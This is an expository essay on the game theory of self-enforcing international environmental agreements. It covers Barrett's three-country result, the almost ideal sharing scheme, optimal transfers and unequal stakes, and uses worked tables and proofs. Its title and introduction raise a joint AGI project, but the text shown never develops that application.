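# Optimal transfers and the size of stable coalitions: results from climate simulations and their bearing on a joint AGI project

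## How climate coalitions are tested for stability

An international environmental agreement is a treaty in which states agree to protect something they share, such as a fishery, the ozone layer or the climate. No higher authority can force states to join or stay, so the agreement lasts only while each member prefers being in it to being out. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing. One way to keep members in is a transfer, a side payment from one country to another in money or something else of value. Can transfers make more countries stay in an agreement, and would the same hold for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work? Such a project would be a single programme owned and run by several states.

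Economists have studied the stability of climate coalitions since about 1990 using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the simplest of their early models, at most three countries cooperate, however many share the problem, and no transfer among them can raise that number. Later studies applied the same test of stability to countries that differ from one another, and their results were more hopeful.

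### The two-stage game

*Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus 2008) sets out the standard test, a two-stage game. In the first stage, all countries decide simultaneously, and only once, whether to join a single agreement. Those that join form the coalition, which is called the grand coalition if it includes every country. In the second stage, all countries choose their abatement, the amount by which they cut emissions. Members choose the amounts that maximise their joint payoff, which is their combined benefits from abatement minus the costs of their own abatement. Each outsider maximises only its own payoff.

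The analyst works backwards, calculating the second-stage payoffs for each possible coalition and then checking whether any country would want to change its first-stage decision. A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. A member deciding whether to leave compares its current payoff with its outside payoff (or free-rider payoff), which is what it would get if it left and the others stayed together.

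Scott Barrett's 1995 report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, *The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural resources*, gives an example in which ten identical countries share a pollution problem. The table shows Barrett's payoffs for some coalition sizes. The last three columns are calculated from these payoffs and are explained below.

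| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Outside payoff of a member | Coalition surplus | Global payoff | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,800 | – | – | 38,000 | 0% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 3,800 | 400 | 44,800 | 4% |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 4,600 | 0 | 57,200 | 12% |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 6,200 | −2,400 | 74,000 | 22% |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 32,600 | −126,000 | 200,000 | 100% |

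The coalition of four is not internally stable, because each member earns 5,600 but would earn 6,200 by leaving. The coalition of three is internally stable, because a member earns 4,600 whether it stays or leaves. It is also externally stable, because an outsider earns 6,200 and would earn only 5,600 by joining.

The outsiders' column rises steadily because they enjoy cleaner air that others pay for. Eyckmans and Finus (2009), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, call this a positive externality, meaning that outsiders gain when the coalition grows. Price cartels also have one, since firms outside the cartel can sell at the higher price. A customs union may have a negative externality, because its common tariff hurts the countries left out. When externalities are positive, countries are tempted to stay out and stable coalitions tend to be small. When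 they are negative, outsiders want to join and the grand coalition typically forms. Applying the climate results to a joint AGI project therefore requires first settling which of the two cases the project resembles.

A second property, superadditivity, holds if the joint payoff of a coalition and a newcomer does not fall when the newcomer joins. In Barrett's example, three members and one outsider earn a total of 3 × 4,600 + 6,200 = 20,000, and a coalition of four earns 22,400. The usual argument for superadditivity is that a merged group can always act as its members did before. Eyckmans and Finus point out that this argument is guaranteed to hold only if the remaining outsiders do not change their behaviour in response. Superadditivity is also not enough for stability. The four countries have 22,400 to share, but each would earn 6,200 if it alone left, and these outside payoffs add up to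 24,800.

Stability also depends on whether any country may join a coalition (open membership) or existing members must agree to admit it (exclusive membership). Finus compares the two in STACO, a climate model with twelve world regions. Without transfers, no coalition is stable under open membership. If entry needs a unanimous vote, a coalition of China and the energy-exporting countries becomes stable, because the pair can turn away regions whose entry would leave China and the exporters worse off. In that version of the model, the pair raises global welfare over a century from 1,960 to 2,190 billion dollars, compared with 6,031 billion under full cooperation.

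To judge such figures economists use a closing-the-gap index. It is the coalition's improvement on no cooperation, divided by the improvement that full cooperation would bring:

(W(S) − W(none)) / (W(all) − W(none)),

where W is global welfare and S the coalition. For China and the energy exporters it comes to 230/4,071, or about 6%. For Barrett's three countries it is 19,200/162,000, about 12%. The same index can be computed for abatement, and there the three countries score lower, about 7%. The index makes models with different units comparable, but it is silent on how wide the gap is. In the climate model of Eyckmans and Finus (2007), in *Measures to enhance the success of global climate treaties*, full cooperation adds 17.7 trillion dollars to the discounted value of world consumption, which is only 0.52% of the total. Much of the benefit arrives late, and discounting shrinks it.

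### Why identical countries stop at three

The number three in Barrett's example has nothing to do with there being ten countries. Suppose n identical countries each have the payoff

bQ − (c/2)q²,

where q is the country's own abatement, Q is everyone's abatement added up, b is what one more unit of abatement anywhere is worth to each country, and c sets how fast abatement gets dearer. An outsider abates until the cost of one more unit, cq, equals its own benefit b, so it chooses q = b/c. A member of a coalition of s countries counts the benefit to all s of them. It abates until cq = sb, which gives q = sb/c. Three members therefore each do three times as much as an outsider.

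Now let one member leave. Its own abatement falls from sb/c to b/c, and it saves

(b²/2c)(s² − 1)

in costs. But total abatement drops as well, for two reasons. The leaver cuts its own effort by (s − 1)b/c. Each of the s − 1 members that remain now counts one country fewer and does b/c less, which takes away another (s − 1)b/c. The lost abatement is 2(s − 1)b/c altogether, and at b per unit it costs the leaver

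(b²/2c) × 4(s − 1).

Staying pays only if the saving is no larger than the loss. That condition is s² − 1 ≤ 4(s − 1), or

s² − 4s + 3 ≤ 0.

The left side factors into (s − 1)(s − 3), so the condition holds from s = 1 to s = 3 and fails for every larger coalition. At s = 3 a member is indifferent between staying and leaving, and economists usually assume that it stays. Larger coalitions are harder to hold together because the saving from leaving grows with the square of the coalition's size, while the loss grows only in proportion to it.

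The total number of countries, n, has dropped out because each outsider abates by b/c whatever the coalition does. A coalition of three countries out of ten closes 12% of the gap, but a coalition of three out of a hundred closes only about 0.1%.

Hoel (1992), in *International Environment Conventions*, modeled countries with the same abatement costs but unequal concern for the environment, and let the median member set a uniform emissions cut. If a country joins whenever the agreement leaves it better off than no agreement would, 67 of 100 countries join and reduce their emissions by almost half. Under the stricter test, in which a country also considers staying out while the others cooperate, only two countries join, and they cut their emissions from 0.99 to 0.98 of the uncontrolled level. Hoel took the two-stage game for this test from an unpublished 1989 paper by Barrett.

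Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, showed that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. This is slightly better than the "tragedy of the commons", in which nobody cooperates. In a later review, *International Environmental Agreements* (1997), the same two economists likened this to a game of chicken, in which some players give way and others profit from it. The model does not determine who gives way. In Barrett's example, an outsider earns 6,200 and a member 4,600, so all ten countries would prefer to be among the seven outsiders.

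Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that a stable coalition can be of almost any size, up to all countries, if the benefit of extra abatement falls as total abatement rises. When many countries share the problem, however, a large coalition forms only if full cooperation would bring little more than no cooperation. Barrett's FAO report explains that one departure from a large group barely hurts the remaining members, so it is not in their interest to reduce their own abatement much in response. This light punishment cannot deter a country from leaving when abatement costs climb steeply, because the temptation to leave is then strong. Barrett likewise concluded in *A Theory of International Co-operation* that a self-enforcing treaty can sustain cooperation among about 200 countries only when the gains are small.

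Barrett's 1994 model also gives members an advantage, because they choose their abatement first, taking into account how outsiders will react. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, doubts that assumption because it is unclear how members could commit to leading, or why identical countries should gain this power by signing. When all countries choose at the same time, Finus finds that a stable coalition has three members under one common form of the payoff and two under another.

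The pessimistic conclusion depends on two assumptions in particular. One is that members aim for the abatement that is best for them jointly. Finus shows that if they settle for a more modest target, each member's burden is lighter, more countries may join, and the treaty can achieve more in total.

The other assumption is that when one country leaves, the rest stay together. In a rival approach, developed by Chander and Tulkens in the 1990s, the whole coalition dissolves. In Barrett's example, a country that left the grand coalition would earn 32,600 if the others stayed together but only 3,800 if the coalition dissolved, so the threat of dissolution would persuade it to stay for 20,000. Countries may not believe this threat, however, because the nine left behind would hurt themselves by disbanding: they earn 16,600 each if they stay together and 3,800 each if they don't. Finus adds that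 a theory in which full cooperation is stable does little to explain why real treaties fall short of it. An intermediate possibility is that countries foresee the chain of departures their own might set off. Carraro and Siniscalco note that the grand coalition can then be stable. The standard test remains weak on this point, because it is unclear which expectation is realistic.

### Why transfers cannot help identical countries

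Transfers among members move money around inside the coalition and add nothing to it. What matters is therefore the coalition surplus, σ(S): the coalition's total payoff minus the sum of its members' outside payoffs. If σ(S) is negative, any division of the total leaves at least one member with less than it could get by leaving. For identical countries with the payoff above,

σ = −(b²/2c) × s(s − 1)(s − 3),

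which is negative for every coalition of more than three. In Barrett's coalition of four each country is 600 short of its outside payoff, and the coalition is 2,400 short. Paying one member 600 to stay only deepens the shortfall of the other three.

The three members of the stable coalition could pay a fourth country to join, but only if they had bound themselves to stay. The newcomer would lose 600 by joining, while each of the three would gain 1,000, so they could contribute 200 apiece to cover its loss and still be 800 better off. But each of them would then have 5,400 inside the coalition and could get 6,200 by leaving. Carraro and Siniscalco proved in 1993 that transfers financed from members' own gains can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, provided there is some commitment to cooperate. Finus objects that the result follows almost trivially from assuming the commitment,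 and that such a commitment does not fit the idea of a self-enforcing agreement. The objection is fair, since the stability test was introduced because states cannot bind themselves.

Identical countries are a special case, however, because they all have the same payoff inside the coalition and the same payoff outside it, so either all of them want to leave or none does. If countries differ, one member may have more than it needs to stay while another has less, and a payment from the first to the second can keep both. Economists call a coalition potentially internally stable when its surplus is large enough for this. Checking whether real countries differ in a way that allows such payments requires numerical estimates for each country, which a model with a single b and a single c doesn't include.

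### From algebra to climate models

Economists get those numbers from integrated assessment models, which are computer models that combine the world economy and the climate. The CLIMNEG World Simulation model (CWS), which Eyckmans and Finus used in 2007, is fairly simple. It divides the world into the United States, Japan, the European Union, China, the former Soviet Union and the rest of the world. In every decade, each region's output goes to consumption, investment, abatement and climate damage. Production causes emissions, which build up in the atmosphere and raise the temperature, and this warming destroys part of every region's output. Each region chooses its investment and abatement for each of 35 decades, or 420 choices in all.

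The stability test is the same as in Barrett's table. With six regions there are 58 possible outcomes: no coalition, the grand coalition and 56 partial ones. The economists solve the model for each outcome, record what every region gets, and compare payoffs inside and outside the coalition.

With identical countries, only the number of members matters, but in CWS it also matters which regions join. A coalition of Japan and the rest of the world closes 46% of the welfare gap, while a coalition of all five regions other than the rest of the world closes 31%. The United States, Japan, the European Union and the former Soviet Union, which Eyckmans and Finus call the "old Kyoto" coalition after the 1997 climate protocol, close about 5%, because the cheap abatement is mostly in China and the rest of the world, which are not members.

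Numerical models can also let outsiders respond to the coalition's cuts, whereas in the algebra above they abate b/c whatever the coalition does. *The stability and effectiveness of climate coalitions* (Lessmann, Kornek and colleagues, 2015) compares five models. In one of them, WITCH, outsiders' extra emissions offset 16% of the abatement of a coalition of rich countries, partly because the coalition's cuts lower the price of oil and outsiders then burn more of it.

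To be this realistic, the models have to rely on estimates that economists dispute. Estimates of abatement costs are fairly similar across the five models, but the models differ on which region has most to lose from further warming, and that strongly affects which regions want to stay in a coalition. Finus defends the models by arguing that few interesting coalition problems can be solved by algebra, so researchers must use either estimated parameters or invented ones. Even so, Finus would draw only qualitative conclusions from the models, and would take those "with a grain of salt".

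## The almost ideal sharing scheme: a four-player example and the general results

When countries differ, a coalition of more than three may have a positive surplus, and some division of its payoff will then keep every member in. But under many divisions, including several standard ones from game theory, at least one member would leave. In a 2004 paper, revised in 2009, Eyckmans and Finus proposed the almost ideal sharing scheme, a way of dividing the payoff that keeps every member in whenever any division can.

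### The rule

Let V(S) be the joint payoff of a coalition S, and uᵢ(S − i) the outside payoff of member i, where S − i is the coalition without i. The coalition surplus is then

σ(S) = V(S) − Σ uᵢ(S − i),

where the sum runs over all members. Under the scheme, member i receives

uᵢ(S − i) + λᵢσ(S).

The weights λᵢ are the members' shares of the surplus. They are nonnegative and add up to one. Members may share the surplus equally, by population or in some other way, so the scheme is a family of rules.

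If σ(S) is zero or more, the coalition is potentially internally stable, and the scheme gives every member at least its outside payoff. If σ(S) is negative, no sharing rule can do this. An economist can therefore check for potential internal stability before choosing a sharing rule. The calculation assumes that no value is lost when members pay one another.

The formula resembles the Nash bargaining solution, in which each player gets what it would have without any agreement, plus a share of the gain from agreeing. Eyckmans and Finus replace the no-agreement payoff with the outside payoff, which changes with the coalition.

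Other economists proposed rules of the same form at about the same time. Weikard (2005), in *Cartel Stability under an Optimal Sharing Rule*, introduced "optimal sharing", and the journal version, Weikard (2009), presents it as a class of rules. Weikard and Dellink (2008), in *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations*, explain that it is optimal in the sense that any coalition that is internally stable under some rule is also internally stable under this one. The rule in McGinty (2007), *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations*, also covers outside payoffs first and then divides the rest according to a benefit-cost ratio. Colmer (2011), in *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements*, treats all these rules as one class. The optimal transfers in the climate-model studies are payments of this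 kind.

### Four players

Eyckmans and Finus illustrate the scheme with an invented game for four players, here called A, B, C and D. Each player gets 0 if no coalition forms. The game has positive externalities and is superadditive.

| Coalition | Its joint payoff | Payoffs of outsiders | Total for all four players | Sum of members' outside payoffs | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | C 1, D 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
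| AC | 1 | B 2⅓, D 3⅓ | 6⅔ | 0 | 1 |
| AD | 2⅓ | B 1, C 2 | 5⅓ | 0 | 2⅓ |
| BC | 3 | A 3⅓, D 1 | 7⅓ | 0 | 3 |
| BD | 1 | A 3⅓, C 2 | 6⅓ | 0 | 1 |
| CD | 1 | A 1, B 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| ABC | 9 | D 4⅓ | 13⅓ | 6⅔ | 2⅓ |
| ABD | 5⅓ | C 3 | 8⅓ | 5⅓ | 0 |
| ACD | 5⅓ | B 7 | 12⅓ | 6⅓ | −1 |
| BCD | 8 | A 4⅓ | 12⅓ | 9 | −1 |
| ABCD | 17⅔ | – | 17⅔ | 18⅔ | −1 |

The coalition ABC has 9 to divide. If A left, B and C would remain, and A would get 3⅓, as shown in the row for BC. B would get 2⅓ by leaving, and C would get 1. These outside payoffs add up to 6⅔, which leaves a surplus of 2⅓. The next table compares the scheme with the conventional solutions that Eyckmans and Finus tested.

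| Division of the 9 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside payoff | 3⅓ | 2⅓ | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2⅓ | 3⅓ | 3⅓ |
| Nucleolus | 1⅔ | 3⅔ | 3⅔ |
| Nash bargaining, equal weights | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nash bargaining, weights 1 : 2 : 3 | 1½ | 3 | 4½ |
| Almost ideal scheme, equal shares | 4.11 | 3.11 | 1.78 |

All four conventional divisions give A less than 3⅓, so A leaves. The Shapley value, for example, gives each member its average contribution over all the orders in which the coalition could assemble. A adds nothing if it comes first, 1 if it comes second, and 6 if it comes last, when it raises the joint payoff from 3 to 9. Each position is equally likely, so A's average contribution is 7/3, or 2⅓. But this has little to do with A's reason to leave, which is that it gets 3⅓ when B and C work together even if it does nothing.

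According to Colmer, conventional schemes generally have this weakness when externalities are positive, because they reward contributions and so may send money to members who would have stayed anyway. Here B and C together receive 3⅓ more than they need, while A is only 1 short. Game theorists designed conventional schemes for games without externalities, where they work well. The almost ideal scheme, awkwardly, pays more to members with more to gain from leaving. With equal shares, A receives the most although its average contribution is the smallest.

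The grand coalition has the highest total, 17⅔, but its members' outside payoffs (4⅓, 7, 3 and 4⅓) add up to 18⅔. No division of the total can therefore keep all four members in without one more unit of money from outside the group. The scheme is only "almost" ideal because transfers among members may not be able to support the best outcome.

The best stable coalition under the scheme is ABC, whose total of 13⅓ is 75.5% of the maximum. The best result among the conventional solutions comes from Nash bargaining with unequal weights, which stabilises CD, with a total of 8, or 45.3% of the maximum. Because the total is 0 without cooperation, these percentages also equal the closing-the-gap index.

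The comparison makes the scheme look somewhat better than it is, because ABC is only one of five coalitions that the scheme makes stable. The others are AD, BD, CD and ABD, and the theory does not determine which of the five will form. Players would reach only 30% of the maximum if they settled on AD, and would do no better than under Nash bargaining if they settled on CD. The 75.5% figure is therefore the best result that transfers can support in this game.

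### A stable coalition always exists, whatever the weights

Under the scheme, both stability tests depend only on whether a surplus is positive or negative. A member of S receives uᵢ(S − i) + λᵢσ(S) and would get uᵢ(S − i) by leaving, so it can gain by leaving only if σ(S) is negative.

Now consider an outsider j, which gets uⱼ(S). If j joins, the coalition becomes S + j, and j's outside payoff is what it would get by leaving again, which is still uⱼ(S). As a member, j would therefore receive uⱼ(S) + λⱼσ(S + j), so it can gain by joining only if σ(S + j) is positive.

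This leads directly to a proof that a stable coalition exists:

1. Start with no coalition. Nobody can leave, so this is internally stable.
2. If no player gains by joining another, the outcome is also externally stable, and the search is over.
3. Otherwise, let a player who would gain join. The surplus of the enlarged coalition must be positive, so none of its members wants to leave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The coalition grows by one player each time, so the search must end, at the latest with the grand coalition, which has no outsiders.

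The search may end with no coalition. Under superadditivity, this cannot be the only stable outcome, because any two players earn at least as much together as they do separately. Every pair then has a surplus of zero or more, so the search can start from a pair.

In the example, suppose A and B begin and members share surpluses equally. C gets 1 as an outsider and would get 1.78 in ABC, so it joins. D gets 4⅓ as an outsider and would get 4.08 in the grand coalition, so it stays out and the search ends at ABC. If C and D begin, the search ends immediately because A and B would each lose by joining.

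Under the Shapley value, the same search never ends. Starting from CD, A gains by joining, but D then gains by leaving, so the coalition becomes AC. B then joins and A leaves, which makes it BC. Finally, D joins and B leaves, which brings the players back to CD. Eyckmans and Finus find that no coalition is stable under the Shapley value in this game. A newcomer may gain by joining even though its entry gives another member reason to leave, whereas under the almost ideal sharing scheme an outsider gains only when the enlarged coalition can give every member at least what it would get by leaving.

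The weights also do not affect which coalitions are stable, as long as they are all positive. A coalition is stable exactly when its surplus is not negative and no outsider could join to create a coalition with a positive surplus. Both conditions depend only on the sign of a surplus, which multiplying by a positive weight does not change. The members can therefore argue about fairness without putting the agreement at risk, at least in the model.

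Eyckmans and Finus allow weights of zero, but this result does not hold when a weight is zero. If C's weight in ABC were zero, C would get 1 in the coalition, the same as it gets outside AB, and would have no reason to join. AB would then be stable, which it is not when all weights are positive. *A New Class of Welfare Maximizing Stable Sharing Rules* (Eyckmans, Finus and Mallozzi, 2012), the later version of the theory, describes the weights as positive.

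Which coalitions are stable also depends on how ties are treated. Eyckmans and Finus assume that an indifferent outsider stays out, whereas Weikard and Dellink assume that it joins. ABD has a surplus of zero, so B is indifferent about joining AD, and A is indifferent about joining BD. Under Weikard and Dellink's assumption, AD and BD are therefore no longer stable, and only CD, ABC and ABD remain.

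### The best coalition that transfers can support is stable

Even if transfers satisfy the members of a coalition with a high total payoff, the coalition is externally unstable if an outsider would gain by joining. Eyckmans and Finus proved in 2004 that, when externalities are positive and the game is superadditive, an outsider who joins cannot make the world as a whole worse off.

The proof is by contradiction. Let S* be the potentially internally stable coalition with the highest total payoff for all players, members and outsiders together. If several tie, let S* be one with the most members. Suppose that an outsider j would gain by joining S*.

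- Since j gains, the surplus of S* + j is positive, so S* + j is also potentially internally stable.
- By superadditivity, the members of S* and j together earn at least as much as before.
- Because externalities are positive, the remaining outsiders earn at least as much as before.

The total payoff is therefore at least as high as before, and the coalition has one more member. This contradicts the choice of S*, so no outsider gains by joining, and S* is stable.

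No other way of dividing the members' payoff can support a higher total. If a coalition is stable under any sharing rule, each member must receive at least its outside payoff, so the coalition must be potentially internally stable, and S* has the highest total of all such coalitions. The members of a stable coalition also do at least as well as they would with no agreement, because each receives at least its outside payoff and, with positive externalities, a coalition never leaves outsiders worse off.

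In the 2009 version, Eyckmans and Finus dropped the assumption of superadditivity, and Eyckmans and colleagues repeated the broader claim in 2012. But the claim can fail without that assumption, as a three-player game shows. Players 1 and 2 together earn 10, while player 3 gets 1 as an outsider. Every other pair earns 0 and also leaves its outsider with 1. All three together earn only 5, and each gets 0 if there is no coalition. Externalities are positive, and the pair of players 1 and 2 gives the highest total payoff, 11. But the grand coalition earns 2 more than the sum of the three outsider payoffs, so player 3 would get more than 1 by joining. The pair is therefore not externally stable, and if player 3 joins, the total falls from 11 to 5.

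The 2009 proof uses a positive surplus as evidence that the enlarged coalition earns more than the same players earned before. But the surplus is measured against outside payoffs, which can be far below what the original members earned before the enlargement. In the three-player game, players 1 and 2 shared 10 before player 3 joined, but each would get only 1 by leaving the grand coalition. Under exclusive membership, players 1 and 2 could refuse to admit player 3.

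The gap probably matters little in practice. The proof works without superadditivity as long as the total payoff of all players does not fall when a coalition gains a member. Eyckmans and Finus report that six economic models with positive externalities, including a global emissions game, all meet this condition, although two are not superadditive.

### When outsiders lose

Weikard found that when externalities are negative, the grand coalition is the only stable coalition under optimal sharing. The proof below assumes strict superadditivity, meaning that a coalition and a newcomer always earn more together than separately.

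Take any coalition of two or more players, number its members from 1 to s, and remove them one at a time, starting with the last. By strict superadditivity, the coalition's joint payoff is more than the payoff of the first s − 1 members plus what member s would get as an outsider to them. The same holds when member s − 1 leaves the smaller coalition, and so on down to member 1. Adding up the steps gives

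V(S) > u₁(no coalition) + u₂(no coalition) + u₃({1, 2}) + … + uₛ({1, …, s − 1}).

With negative externalities, an outsider never does better when the coalition is larger. In the sum above, member 3 is an outsider to a coalition of only members 1 and 2, whereas if it alone left S, it would be an outsider to all the other members. Each payoff in the sum is therefore at least as high as the same member's outside payoff in the full coalition, so V(S) is greater than the sum of the outside payoffs and σ(S) is positive.

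Since this is true of every coalition with at least two members, no member gains by leaving, and with positive weights every outsider gains by joining. Only the grand coalition has no outsiders, so it is the only stable one. Ordinary superadditivity allows a merger to leave the joint payoff unchanged, so a surplus might be zero and an outsider might be indifferent. It is still enough for this result if, as Weikard and Dellink assume, indifferent outsiders join.

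Suppose three countries earn 3 each without an agreement. Any two that form a customs union earn 7 together, while the country left out gets 1. All three together earn 10. Removing the members one at a time gives 10 > 7 + 1 and 7 > 3 + 3, so 10 > 3 + 3 + 1. Each country would get 1 if it alone left the three-country union, so paying all three their outside payoffs takes 3 of the 10 and leaves a surplus of 7.

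A member of a stable coalition can still be worse off than it was without an agreement. If one country's weight is 0.1, it receives 1 + 0.7 = 1.7. This is less than the 3 it had before any agreement, but it stays because it would get only 1 by leaving. Eyckmans and Finus acknowledge that the scheme cannot guarantee members their no-agreement payoff when externalities are negative. Superadditivity alone also does not ensure that the grand coalition is best for the world, since each enlargement hurts those still outside. The grand coalition is best in their customs-union example, but in one model of research joint ventures, whether it is best depends on the parameters.

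### Limits of the scheme

The theory allows only one coalition, so the four-player table has no row in which AB and CD both form. Yet a player who left ABC might prefer to team up with D. That player's outside payoff would then depend on what D could get elsewhere, and D's would depend on the offers of other players. Eyckmans and colleagues expect this to complicate the analysis greatly, because the outside payoff would no longer be a single, well-defined number.

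The theory also considers only one player's move at a time. This matters less for departures when externalities are positive, because two members who leave together and then act alone leave a smaller coalition behind, so neither gets more than it would by leaving alone. It matters more for joint entry. CD is stable because A and B would each lose by joining alone, but if both joined and the members shared the grand coalition's shortfall equally, all four players would be better off than under CD. The grand coalition would not last, since each member could then gain by leaving, but the example shows that all players may prefer another coalition to a stable one.

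With negative externalities, countries can gain by leaving together. Suppose two of the three countries in the customs union have weights of 0.1 and receive 1.7 each. Neither would gain by leaving alone, but if both leave, the union ends and each gets 3. With equal weights, each country receives 3⅓, and two of them would not gain by leaving together. So the weights can affect stability against joint departures, though not against single ones. Eyckmans and Finus suggested in 2004 that later work should use stability tests that include moves by several players.

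Finally, the scheme does not explain the weights. In ABC, C's payoff can be anything from 1 to 3⅓, depending on its share of the surplus. Eyckmans and Finus interpret the weights as bargaining power but do not derive them from any model of bargaining.

Eyckmans and colleagues argue for equal weights from three conditions: members divide the whole joint payoff, a member's share of two games combined equals the sum of its shares in each, and a player's payoff does not depend on its name. They conclude that only an equal division of the surplus meets all three, but an equal division of the entire joint payoff meets them too. In ABC that would give each player 3, and A would leave because it would get 3⅓ outside.

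## Unequal stakes: when side payments can hold a large coalition

Transfers can hold a coalition of more than three countries together if some countries gain much more from abatement than others, but not if the countries are identical. Without transfers, unequal gains make cooperation harder.

### What a member gains by staying

The model with identical countries can be extended by letting countries differ in their stake bᵢ, the value to country i of one more unit of abatement. The cost slope c is still the same for every country. In a coalition of s members whose stakes add up to B, each member abates B/c, while an outsider i abates bᵢ/c.

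If member i left, the other s − 1 members would no longer take its stake into account, and each would abate bᵢ/c less. Since i values each unit at bᵢ, staying brings it (s − 1)bᵢ²/c. In return, it has to abate B/c instead of bᵢ/c. The first of these extra units costs i about as much as i gains from it, and the last costs B − bᵢ more than that. Over (B − bᵢ)/c units, the net loss adds up to (B − bᵢ)²/2c. Country i's payoff inside the coalition therefore exceeds its outside payoff by

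(1/c)[(s − 1)bᵢ² − ½(B − bᵢ)²].

Adding up this expression over all members gives the coalition surplus:

σ(S) = (1/c)[(1 − s/2)B² + (s − 3/2)Σbᵢ²].

With more than two members, the first term is negative. The second is positive, and for a given B it grows as the stakes become more unequal. The surplus is zero or more when

Σbᵢ²/B² ≥ (s − 2)/(2s − 3).

The left side is the Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It equals 1/s if all s members have equal stakes and approaches 1 if one member has nearly the entire stake. *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2015) derives the threshold, which rises with the size of the coalition but always stays below one half. A member with a large enough stake can therefore hold together a coalition of any size.

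### An example with four countries

In an invented example, four countries have stakes of 7, 1, 1 and 1, the cost slope c is 1, and there are no outsiders. In the grand coalition, each country abates 10 units, for a total of 40, and each bears a cost of 50.

| | Large country | Each small country | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 45.5 | 9.5 | 74 |
| Grand coalition without transfers | 230 | −10 | 200 |
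| Outside payoff | 87.5 | 27.5 | 170 |
| Grand coalition, each small country receives 37.5 | 117.5 | 27.5 | 200 |

Without transfers, each small country gets −10 in the coalition and would get 27.5 by leaving. The large country can pay each of them the difference, 37.5, and still keep 117.5, compared with 87.5 if it left. The surplus is 200 − 170 = 30, and here the large country keeps all of it.

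If the four countries instead have equal stakes of 2.5, the grand coalition is again worth 200, or 50 to each member. But each would get 59.375 by leaving, so the coalition is 37.5 short of what it needs to keep all four.

With equal stakes, three of the four countries cooperate, with or without transfers, and close 67% of the welfare gap. With stakes of 7, 1, 1 and 1 and no transfers, no coalition is stable, because a small country always gains by leaving a coalition that includes the large one, and the large country always gains by joining a coalition of small ones. With transfers, the grand coalition is the only stable one, and it closes the whole gap.

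### How unequal the stakes must be

The next table applies the threshold to two cases, in which either one or two members have a large stake and each of the others has a stake of 1.

| Members | Index needed | One large member: minimum stake | Its share of all stakes | Two large members: minimum stake of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | any | any | any |
| 4 | 0.400 | 4.24 | 59% | 7.87 |
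| 5 | 0.429 | 6.74 | 63% | 18.16 |
| 7 | 0.455 | 11.63 | 66% | 50.69 |
| 10 | 0.471 | 18.91 | 68% | 129.45 |

Any three countries can form a coalition with a surplus of zero or more, because the index for three members is never below one third. With optimal transfers, inequality therefore cannot push the size of a stable coalition below three. Larger coalitions need one very dominant member, whose required share approaches 71% as the number of members grows.

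A large coalition is much harder to hold together when it has two equally large members. Even if those two have all the stakes, the index is only one half, which leaves almost no room for other members. Three equally large members cannot hold a fourth country, because the index would be below one third and a coalition of four needs 0.4.

Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008), in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, reached the same conclusion in a model with two types of country, which differ only in how much damage they suffer from pollution. One or two high-damage countries can pay low-damage ones to join, and the number they can pay for rises with the difference in damages. The paper's minimum stakes for a coalition with one high-damage member, 3.73 for four members and 15.94 for ten, are too low because of a mistake in simplifying the general formula. A separate calculation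 in the appendix gives the correct value for four members, 4.24. A country with a stake of 4 therefore falls slightly short of being able to hold three low-damage ones, contrary to what the paper suggests.

Other economists had found parts of this result. Weikard's paper on optimal sharing uses a model in which every country may differ, and shows that transfers can stabilise the grand coalition if one country's stake is large enough. Barrett's *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001) also has two types of country, but each can only pollute or abate, with nothing in between. According to Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, Barrett argues that strong inequality changes the game because it effectively commits some countries to staying out of any agreement that lacks transfers, so the others know they have to pay them to join.

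None of these results requires countries to commit to membership in advance. Petrakis and Xepapadeas (1996) showed that environmentally concerned countries could pay all the others to join, but their result depends on the assumption that the concerned countries were already bound to cooperate. In the example above, the large country pays because it gets more inside the coalition than outside, even after the payments.

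In a 1997 model by Hoel and Schneider, by contrast, the prospect of receiving a transfer makes countries less willing to join, which shrinks the largest stable coalition. The countries in this model differ only in a non-environmental cost, which represents social norms and depends on how many others have signed. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge attribute the result to the particular form of that cost. Still, countries may hold out for payment when they would otherwise have joined for free, and the two-stage game leaves out this possibility.

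### Why a large coalition may achieve little

A large coalition can still leave out most of the countries that matter. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements - Stability with Transfers among Countries*, studied a model with equal numbers of high-damage and low-damage countries. Damage grows with the square of total emissions, so each extra tonne does more harm than the one before. They could not solve the model algebraically with transfers, so they used simulations.

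They found that a stable coalition can contain every low-damage country but at most two high-damage ones. When damages are small, such a coalition requires almost the same inequality between countries as in the linear model. One high-damage country can then keep ten low-damage ones in the coalition if its damages rise about 21 times as steeply as theirs. When damages are larger, the required ratio can exceed 65.

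In the largest example, there are 100 countries of each type. Without transfers, two high-damage countries cooperate and total emissions are 199.69. With transfers, 100 low-damage countries join them, but emissions fall only to 199.10 and global welfare rises only from 1,752 to 1,757. Full cooperation would cut emissions to about 154 and raise welfare to about 1,923. A coalition of 102 of the 200 countries therefore closes less than 3% of the welfare gap between the outcome without transfers and full cooperation.

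The four-country example had the opposite result because its only country with a large stake was a member. In the model of Diamantoudi and colleagues, 98 of the 100 countries that suffer most stay outside. The members abate for one another's benefit, so they take little account of the harm to those 98. Whether transfers achieve much depends on how many countries have large stakes, as well as on how large those stakes are. A world where half the countries have high stakes and half have low stakes is very unequal, but its stakes are not concentrated in one or two countries.

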